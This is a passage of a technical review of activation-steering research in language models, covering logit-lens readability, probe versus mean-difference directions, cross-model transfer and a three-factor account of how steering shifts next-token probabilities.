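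The scores also carry over between models. Accuracy on Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects on Llama-3.1-8B with a rank correlation of 0.88, and accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted them with a correlation of 0.85. These results fit Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability rankings are similar across models. Billa recommends screening concepts on a small model before spending computation on a large one.

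### Absent, unreadable and readable concepts

Billa sorts concepts into three regimes according to which of the two readings succeeds.

| Concept is | Nonlinear probe | Output layer | Billa's prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | No steering method works | Arithmetic in Mamba-1.4B, which gets every problem wrong |
| Present but not readable | Succeeds | Fails | The mean difference fails, but other methods may work | Sequences at the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B |
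| Readable | Succeeds | Succeeds | The mean difference works | Europe/Asia in Llama-3.1-8B |

The evidence is strongest for concepts the output layer can read. Steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. For sequences, steering at Gemma's layer 13 had no effect, as predicted. The claim about absent concepts is untested because Billa did not steer Mamba. It is probably too strong, since adding the output weights for "7" at the last layer makes "7" more likely whether or not the model can do arithmetic.

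For concepts that are present but not readable, Billa suggests amplifying sparse autoencoder features, and counts this as a nonlinear method. But amplifying a feature adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, as linear steering does. The two methods differ in how researchers find the direction.

Part of the evidence that a concept can be present without being readable by the output layer comes from Billa's trained probe, which scored above 93% even at the early layers where steering did nothing. Choosing the layer by the probe's accuracy worked badly for sequences, giving a gain of 0.004 when the best available was 0.350. It worked quite well for arithmetic, giving 0.113 when the best available was 0.130.

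The 93% is somewhat suspect because Billa's description suggests that the probe separated prompts with the target answer from all the others, and these groups were very unequal in size. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November", so a probe that always predicted "not November" would be right 98% of the time. For "Spanish", it would be 90%. The general point still holds, because Billa found the same pattern for refusal with equal groups of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. At the first three layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a refusal direction separated 65% to 88% of the examples, but steering along it had no effect or a slightly negative one.

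Billa also tested whole completions, using 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London". In Gemma-2-2B, the output layer could not read any of the answers before layer 20, and its accuracy peaked at 20% at layer 22. Adding the London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the model and a common default for steering, didn't change the text. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Its accuracy peaked at 60% at layer 13 of 16, and steering there produced text that placed the British government in Paris. Steering at layer 8 had no effect.

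### Depth as a rival explanation

Both examples compare a late layer with a middle one, and late layers might steer better for reasons unrelated to readability. In the five original families, the rank correlation between logit-lens accuracy and steering effect was 0.78 across all combinations of family and layer. After controlling for layer number, the Pearson correlation was 0.51, and it was significant in four of the five families individually. Readability therefore seems to help predict steering effect beyond what depth alone predicts. However, this control assumes a linear relationship with depth, whereas accuracy stays at zero for most of the model and then rises steeply.

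Billa's second control shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real correlation. Any two quantities that rise with depth would pass this test, because shuffling also destroys the depth trend. Billa also measured how strongly random noise at each layer disturbed the output, a measure unrelated to any particular answer. In three of the five families, this disturbance correlated negatively with the steering effect, and the correlation was stronger than that of logit-lens accuracy.

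Choosing a layer by logit-lens accuracy hardly improves on a fixed rule. Always steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 24, the second to last, gave the same result in three families and a slightly worse one in the other two. Billa had to exclude the final layer by hand, because the measure would otherwise have chosen it for geography, and steering at that layer achieved 0.1% of the best effect. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, logit-lens accuracy for geography fell to 0.2% at the final layer, which is odd because the logit lens should reproduce the model's own prediction there. Billa attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation; the code may have normalised the final hidden state twice.

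These controls apply to the choice of layer within a family, not to the correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, which use only each family's best value.

### How much the shared output layer builds in

A more serious problem for those correlations is that the predictor and the outcome both pass through the output layer. If $\mathbf{u}_w$ is the list of output weights for the word $w$, then, leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives $w$ a logit of $\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}$ for the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. For the steering vector $\mathbf{s}$, it follows that

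$$\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{s} = (\text{average logit of } w \text{ where } w \text{ is correct}) - (\text{average logit of } w \text{ elsewhere})$$

If the later layers changed nothing, adding $\mathbf{s}$ would raise the logit of $w$ by exactly this amount. Logit-lens accuracy is high when $w$ scores highest where it is correct and lower elsewhere, which also makes the difference large. So near the end of the model, the correlation almost follows from the arithmetic alone.

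In Billa's data, the direct push on the target word, computed by passing the steering vector through the output layer, had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect in three models, so most of the relationship could come from this route. Logit-lens accuracy correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.86 to 0.90, perhaps because it also reflects whether the model can do the task. In Gemma-2-2B, it was between 47% and 95% on prompts that the model answered correctly and at most 17% on the others. The model's ordinary accuracy might therefore predict steering about as well as logit-lens accuracy does.

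The predictions from one model to another can't come from shared output weights, but they could arise because the same prompts are easy for both models. Vector length also complicates the result, as it did for the questionnaires, because Billa too added the raw mean difference. In the ten families whose vector lengths Billa lists for Gemma-2-2B, length has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the steering effect, compared with 0.55 for logit-lens accuracy. Ten families are too few to tell which predicts better.

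Experiments on tool choice separate steering's direct push on the output words from its other effects. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a request and a list of 15 tools, then used mean differences to steer them toward a different tool. They then removed the part of the steering vector that lay along the output weights of the tool names. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 attempts to switch tools then succeeded, so steering there had worked by raising the tool name's score. At the middle layers where steering had the largest advantage over a direct push, 92% to 100% of the switches still worked. Wu and colleagues tested three models and chose the layers using the same requests they tested on.

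This is hard to reconcile with Billa's claim that a mean difference fails unless it is aligned with the output layer. One difference is that the tool names were in the prompt, so the vector may only have had to influence which name the model copied. Trained vectors also work at many depths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, and this improved mathematical reasoning at most layers. In a Qwen model, the last-layer vector mainly made answers begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors at earlier layers changed the final hidden state in a quite different direction from the last-layer vector.

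A better lens may remove part of the conflict. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change at a given layer affects the final hidden state, averages this effect over about a thousand texts, and uses the average to translate that layer's hidden state before applying the output layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it produced interpretable readings at middle layers where the logit lens mostly did not.

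The researchers split each concept's vector into a part that the Jacobian lens could read, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the item the model had chosen to name. The readable part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. Output alignment therefore seems to matter in the middle layers too, when it is measured with a lens that accounts for what the later layers do. A vector could steer the model even if it appears unaligned under the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on the much older GPT-2.

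Sparse autoencoder features are separate evidence that alignment isn't just a stand-in for depth. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt and scored it by whether the words that the logit lens assigned to it became more likely. Among features from the later layers of two Gemma models, keeping only those with the highest scores raised the average number of these words in steered text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The score and the outcome are based on the same words, so some of this improvement also follows from how they are defined. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token worked even better.

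Billa's main tests all require single-token answers. Billa proposes using the first token of a longer answer, or adding up the probabilities of several suitable words, but has not tested either systematically. Refusal has no single word to look for, so Billa measured separability instead and found that its rank correlation with the steering effect across eight layers was 0.945. This supports separability as a predictor, but does not show whether output alignment can predict steering for traits that a model expresses in many different words.

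## Truthfulness and sentiment: the best direction for detecting and the best for steering

Braun's results left open whether the direction that best detects a concept also changes the output most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment by using each of a range of directions for both detection and steering. In this section, strength means separability, usually reported as the AUROC along a stated direction.

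### Why the best separating direction tilts

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. On average, the first number is 2 higher in the group with the concept than in the group without it, and the second is 1 higher, so the mean difference is $\mathbf{s}=(2,1)$. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently.

The first number differs more between the groups, but its spread of 2 is as large as the difference. The second differs by only 1, but its spread is 0.5, which makes it the better clue. The Fisher discriminant takes this into account by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance $\Sigma$. Here that just means dividing each number by its variance:

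$$\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{s} = (2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5,\ 4)$$

This direction is about 56 degrees away from the mean difference. Its $d'$ is 2.24, compared with 1.24 along the mean difference, and no other direction better separates bell-shaped groups with the same covariance. If both numbers had the same variance, the two directions would be the same.

Sadeghi and Becker connect the two with a family of directions:

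$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{s}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\lambda$ adds the same amount to the variance of every dimension. A larger $\lambda$ makes the differences in variance between dimensions matter less and brings the direction closer to the mean difference. $\lambda$ is expressed in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension, which is 2.125 in the example.

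| $\lambda$ | Angle from the mean difference | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 56° | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| $\tau$ | 26° | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| $10\tau$ | 4° | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0° | 1.24 | 0.81 |

In a real model, the best detector has a $\lambda$ above zero. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than a hidden state has dimensions, so they couldn't estimate all the variances, and $\Sigma$ had no inverse.

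A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one for steering. In the example, the hidden state moves by (2, 1) on average when the concept goes from absent to present. A push of the same length along the Fisher discriminant would move the second number by 2.2, more than four times its usual spread, and the first by less than 0.3. Im and Li (2025) make a similar point in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* about an idealised case where every pair of examples differs by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier may only approximate it.

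Mean differences and logistic regression sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 or 0.99. For honesty in Qwen, where the two groups' activations overlapped more, it was 0.80.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

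Earlier comparisons favoured the mean difference for steering. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the mean difference classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, but influenced the model's output more. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered Meta's LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score, which rewards answers that are both true and informative, rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the mean difference, but only to 34.8% with a probe's direction.

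But Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each direction, and steering with the mean difference changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text much more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when these probabilities are unchanged, was 0.27 for the mean difference and 0.06 for the probe's direction. Some of the mean difference's advantage may therefore come from stronger steering.

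Sadeghi and Becker removed this difference by comparing all directions at the same KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, they set the limit at the divergence that a moderate push along the mean difference produced, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. They also gave every direction the same length before scaling the push, so a long mean difference didn't have the built-in advantage it had in Braun's and Billa's experiments.

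They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and in the main experiment they measured and steered at the same layer, a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift in log-odds from eight negative words to eight positive ones. Both measures can change even if the model's answer stays the same.

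### Where detection and steering worked best

In all three models and for both concepts, detection was best at a $\lambda$ of $\tau$ to $3\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC along the mean difference was 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest at a $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

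Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were nearer the mean difference than the best detecting directions were. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The pattern also held when the probe and the steering prompt used the same text. The 60 combinations aren't independent, since they come from three models and two concepts.

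Most of this follows if the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The detecting end of the family had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along the mean difference, so it should steer much less. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case.

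The prediction was less accurate for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where directions between the two ends steered better than predicted. In all three models, a direction chosen on one set of reviews had a 27% to 56% larger effect on another set than the mean difference did. This gain was unstable. Sadeghi and Becker had built the directions from up to 120 words of each review but steered after only 24 words and the closing phrase. When they built the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, the main experiment showed no clear gain, but a gain appeared at some other layers and, in two models, when they rotated the hidden state instead of adding a vector.

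The mean difference still isn't always the best vector, because it can also pick up other differences between the groups. To test this, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, drew about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from one group of topics. The resulting mean-difference vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Their method keeps only the part of the vector along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and its score fell far less on the same skewed data. With settings tuned for each concept, it beat the mean difference in all 12 combinations of model and task, but with one fixed setting it did slightly worse on personality traits in Gemma.

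### Moving directions between models

Tan and colleagues and Billa found that the same concepts tend to steer well in different models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested whether the directions themselves carry over. From a smaller Gemma model, they took vectors that change the response language and transferred them to a larger one. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

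Sadeghi and Becker moved both probes and steering vectors between their three models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text to translate one model's hidden states into another's. A steering vector is a shift in hidden state, so the map from the source model to the target model translates it directly. A probe scores the source model's hidden states, so using it on the target requires the reverse map, which converts the target's hidden states into the source's.

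Three models and two concepts give 12 ordered pairs. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 pairs. However, nine pairs were inconclusive under the rules Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, mostly because the transferred mean differences kept between 50% and 80% of the steering effect.

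The comparison also favours probes, because an AUROC close to 1 can barely change when a probe gets worse. Measured by $d'$, the probes kept only 65% to 79% of their performance and were ahead in nine pairs. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

The sentiment vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen into Gemma produced about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own mean-difference vector, even though their cosine similarities with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of Gemma's mean-difference vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

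### Steering toward "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried to make the models admit ignorance on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they recorded each model's most likely answer and five random samples. They then built a vector by subtracting the questions with at least one correct answer among the six from those with none.

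They counted only questions for which none of the six samples was correct. They called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of the samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. The table gives the rise in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
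| Qwen | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of the same vector at the same strength therefore varied greatly with how confident the model was in its answer. Random vectors also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, so part of the difference is that almost any vector can move an uncertain answer. This limits what a single strength score for a concept can predict. It also makes the method less useful, because users are least likely to catch confident errors.

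The best directions for detecting and steering this concept differed less. Steering along the best probe's direction had 73% to 100% of the effect on uncertain errors that steering along the mean difference had.

### Accurate detection without control

The experiments on truthfulness and sentiment compare directions for the same concept, so they can't establish whether strongly represented concepts can be steered better than weakly represented ones. They show that a direction can detect a concept well even when steering along it barely affects the model. As in Billa's experiments, detection was also accurate at some layers where the mean difference had almost no steering effect. These are the results of the layer sweep for Llama, with the AUROC of the best direction and the steering effect of the mean difference.

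| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 10 and 28, detection of truthfulness hardly changed, but the steering effect almost disappeared. The side-effect limit was set separately at each layer, and for truthfulness it was highest at layer 28, so a tighter limit can't explain the drop. Steering sentiment still worked well at the same late layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the drop either.

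Measuring separability along the steering vector itself, as Braun did, only partly avoids the problem. In Gemma, the mean-difference vector for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60, close to chance, yet steering with it raised the true answer's relative log-likelihood by 0.56, compared with 0.33 in Llama. A vector can separate the groups poorly because it contains a large component that varies a lot but barely affects the output.

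A direction can also detect a concept well but fail to steer the model as intended. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. The mean-difference direction separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The angle between the detecting and steering directions didn't help predict such failures, because it was close to chance both for this behaviour and for one that was easy to steer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a Gemma model encoded whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but steering along that direction didn't reliably change its risk-taking.

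Differences in how the questions were labeled may explain why a mean-difference vector increased "I don't know" answers on PopQA but reduced refusals in Galeone and colleagues' experiment. Sadeghi and Becker sorted questions by the model's own answers, and the model had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in the "unknown" group. Their vector therefore mostly captured the difference between declining and answering correctly. Galeone and colleagues sorted questions by whether the entity exists, but Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Sorting those questions by whether Gemma refused would test this explanation.

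## Fifty concepts and three conditions for changing the output

Probes can detect truthfulness at layers where steering hardly changes the answer, and the same vector can change uncertain answers much more than confident ones. To explain this, Shafran and Geva worked out what determines how steering affects a next-token prediction, then tested their explanation on 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In this section, strength means separability, measured by how accurately a linear probe detects the concept.

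### From a push to a change in probability

Each concept has a list of words that express it. For refusal, the list might include "cannot" and "won't". Shafran and Geva add up the probabilities of these words as the next token and measure steering's success by how much the total rises.

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\mathbf{v}$ to a hidden state. The later layers are nonlinear, but their response is nearly proportional to $\mathbf{v}$ if $\mathbf{v}$ is small enough. The logits therefore change by $\Delta\mathbf{z}\approx J\mathbf{v}$, where the Jacobian, $J$, is a table of how fast each word's logit changes with each number in the hidden state.

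The probabilities that softmax produces have to add up to 1, so a word $w$ gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, in which each word counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\Delta p_w \approx p_w\,(\Delta z_w - \overline{\Delta z})$$

Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a list with a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other word. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives the covariance between $\mathbf{r}$ and the logit changes, again weighted by probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

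$$\text{change in concept probability}\approx\underbrace{\sigma(\Delta\mathbf{z})}_{\text{capacity}}\times\underbrace{\sigma(\mathbf{r})}_{\text{responsiveness}}\times\underbrace{\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{r},\Delta\mathbf{z})}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity is how unevenly the push changes the logits, since raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's words before steering. Alignment is 1 if the push favours exactly the concept's words and negative if it favours their competitors. Unlike the logit lens, alignment takes into account how the later layers transform the push in that particular text.

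The table uses an invented three-word vocabulary with a concept word, a rival and a third word. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in every row except the second.

| Start of concept word | Logit changes (concept, rival, third) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |
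| 0.3 | +1, +2, 0 | 0.78 | 0.46 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0.46 | undefined | 0 |

When the push raises only the concept word's logit, the word's probability $p$ changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ with respect to that logit. The rate is 0.21 at a probability of 0.3, but about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. Reaching a probability of 0.5 takes a rise of 0.85 logits from 0.3 and 4.6 logits from 0.01. The rate is also about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, because the probability is already close to 1. In the third row, the concept word's logit rises but its probability falls, because the rival's logit rises more.

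The second row also shows that the factors are not fully independent. Capacity weights each word by its probability, so a push that acts only on an unlikely word scores low on both capacity and responsiveness.

Responsiveness affects some steering scores but not others. Braun measured steering by the difference between two logits, which changes by the same amount however likely the two answers were initially. Billa measured it by the rise in a word's probability, so some of Billa's concepts may have looked unsteerable partly because the target word was very unlikely in the test prompts. Responsiveness could also explain why Sadeghi and Becker's vector rarely turned confident errors into "I don't know", because a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer assigns little probability to any other.

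### A few dozen sensitive directions

GPT-4.1 mini completed each of 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. Shafran and Geva used these sentences to build a mean difference and a probe for every concept at five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the way through each model. A concept's word list contained every token that occurred in its training sentences but in none of the neutral ones. This rule is crude because a few hundred neutral sentences leave out many ordinary words, which could then count as expressing the concept.

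They first tested whether capacity predicts how much a push changes the output. For a small push, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities should be half the square of the product of capacity and the push's strength. The prediction closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions.

They then measured how widely each model's sensitivity was spread over the possible directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity along direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

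$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This number would be 25 if a model were equally sensitive to 25 directions and insensitive to the others. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions of a hidden state. It grew with depth, from 8–13 in the early layers to 37–97 in the late ones. The sensitive directions also differed between texts, so a model may use many more overall.

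Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length, and 26% more than probes. This may help explain why, in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, mean differences steered better than the directions that detected concepts best. But a 90% advantage is small when so few directions have much effect on the output. If the model were equally sensitive to those directions and insensitive to all others, a mean difference with that capacity would have only about 2% to 4% of its squared length in them. Most of a typical steering vector would then have very little effect on the output.

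### Words the context already allows

To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva steered at increasing strengths and recorded which tokens gained probability. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering. Large gains for other tokens appeared only in text that had become much less fluent, mostly in Llama and Mistral. Steering in random directions produced the same pattern, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than from the steering vector.

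This limit is loose, because the top 2.5% in Gemma contains about 6,400 tokens, most of which would be very unlikely in any given sentence. The result is therefore good evidence that fluent steering doesn't promote words the context practically rules out, but much weaker evidence that the promoted words have to be ones a reader would call likely.

### Directions that change with the text

For alignment, Shafran and Geva calculated which direction would most efficiently promote a concept's words at each position in eight neutral texts. Their formula has the same form as the regularised Fisher discriminant's, but uses the later layers' sensitivity in place of the spread of the hidden states.

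In the early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts were almost at right angles. In the later layers they were more similar, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When moved from one text to another, the best direction kept less than a tenth of its alignment in the early layers and at most 40% in the later ones.

These results probably overstate how much a concept's direction depends on the text, because a direction optimised for a single prediction can depend on details of that text that are useless elsewhere. Another direction could work moderately well in all eight texts without being the best in any of them, and a mean difference over hundreds of examples is more likely to be such a direction. A fairer test of fixed steering vectors would compare the alignment of the mean difference itself across texts.

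One example compares positions within the same prompt, "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The researchers applied the mean difference for green at each position and calculated its effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The predicted effect of applying the difference at "green" was 3.2 times that at the last position, although "green" is seven positions earlier.

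### How the factors combine

The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. Shafran and Geva added each concept's mean difference at the last token or at one of the seven before it, and measured how much this changed the probability of the concept words after the last token. For each model, layer and concept, they labelled the top quarter of values on each factor as high and the bottom quarter as low. They then compared the eight possible combinations of high and low, leaving out cases in the middle half on any factor.

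When only capacity was low, the effect was 84% smaller than when all three factors were high, and when only responsiveness was low, it was 95% smaller. When only alignment was low, the vector made the concept's words less likely on average. When all three were low, the effect was practically zero.

Much of this follows from the formula, since a product is small whenever one of its factors is. Low alignment reverses the effect because a correlation can be negative. The experiment shows that the formula remains useful for pushes of a realistic size. It also shows how often exactly one factor is low, which the formula can't predict. This happened in 26% to 31% of the compared cases, whereas independent factors would give 37.5%. The factors therefore tend to rise and fall together, and high capacity with low responsiveness was particularly uncommon.

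A test on longer texts is less circular because another model graded the result. At each generation step, Shafran and Geva calculated the product of the three factors for every position and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest values. They compared this with steering a random quarter or the lowest quarter. The score, from 0 to 1, combines how well the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is.

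| Model | Random positions | Highest product | Lowest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Choosing positions by the product improved on random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. The method is demanding because it needs a list of target words and new derivatives at every step, and the comparison doesn't include steering at every position. Even at the best positions, scores differed between concepts with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some concepts remained much easier to steer than others.

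### Probes that keep only what the model reacts to

If a probe steers poorly because it relies on directions that the later layers ignore, removing those directions should improve its steering. Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivity over a concept's training examples and found up to 128 directions with the highest average. They then trained a logistic probe as usual, but projected it back onto those directions after every update. They call the result a causal probe.

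With 128 directions, or about 3% of the dimensions, median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. The gains were largest in the early and middle layers and came mainly from stronger expression of the concept rather than better fluency.

This comparison changed only the permitted directions and kept the concept, examples and training method the same. It is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation would be that ordinary probes steer less well because of directions the model doesn't use. But the causal probes often did no better than plain mean differences, so they are more useful for explaining why ordinary probes fail than as a new way of steering.

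The experiments do not show whether concepts that are easier to detect are also easier to steer. Shafran and Geva had detection and steering scores for all 50 concepts but did not report the correlation between them. They also drew the concepts from a list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in language models, so concepts that models represent only weakly may be missing. Those concepts would be the most useful for testing the prediction.

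Their account suggests another reason why concepts might differ. If a concept's words are plausible in many sentences, its responsiveness will usually be high, and the model could be easy to steer toward it even if its representation is not especially strong. A study that correlates separability with the rise in a word's probability should therefore control for how likely the word was before steering.

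### One vector for four tasks

The three-factor formula describes small pushes, but steering often uses large ones, which can behave quite differently. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) demonstrates this with two experiments that test two ideas from a 2024 Anthropic research update by Chris Olah. The first is that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same concept, or more confidence that it is present. The second is that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together.

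In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four strengths, without steering it toward the other three. One task was to write in a negative tone, for instance when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task, and their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

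Neither result is possible with very small vectors, because doubling such a vector doubles its effect on every word, and adding two of them adds their effects. At least some of Hewitt's vectors must therefore have moved the hidden states beyond the range in which the model responds proportionally.

Competition between outputs could produce a change of task even if the direction affects the logits in the same way at every strength. Suppose a vector of strength $\alpha$ gives one word a logit of $\alpha$ and another a logit of $2\alpha-3$. Both logits change linearly, but the second word overtakes the first when the strength passes 3.

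Overlapping directions could explain the sum. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that when a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, steering one moves others. If three equally long vectors lie in a plane, with the outer two each 60 degrees from the middle one, the outer two add up to exactly the middle one. Each outer vector alone moves the hidden state only half that far in the middle direction. If the model switches to a task only when the hidden state has moved most of the way along that task's vector, each outer vector produces its own task and their sum produces the third.

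Under either explanation, the description "the direction for negative sentiment" is incomplete unless it also specifies how strongly a researcher steers along that direction and which other vectors are present.

Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so one could object that a mean difference between real examples would be more natural. Hewitt replies that averages of hidden states are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, but accepts that some definition of naturalness might exclude these counterexamples. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address how common such vectors are. Gradient descent searched thousands of dimensions for a vector with four uses, whereas nothing in the calculation of a mean difference favours such a vector. A better guide to everyday practice would be to steer with the mean differences of many ordinary concepts over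 a wide range of strengths, and record whether unrelated concepts take over.

Large pushes also change the length of the hidden state. Critics cited in *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* argue that this takes hidden states outside their normal range and so degrades the model's output. Some methods therefore rotate the hidden state toward the concept while keeping its length fixed, and they steer better on several benchmarks. The post argues that this earlier work did not sufficiently test whether the improvement comes from keeping the length exactly the same.

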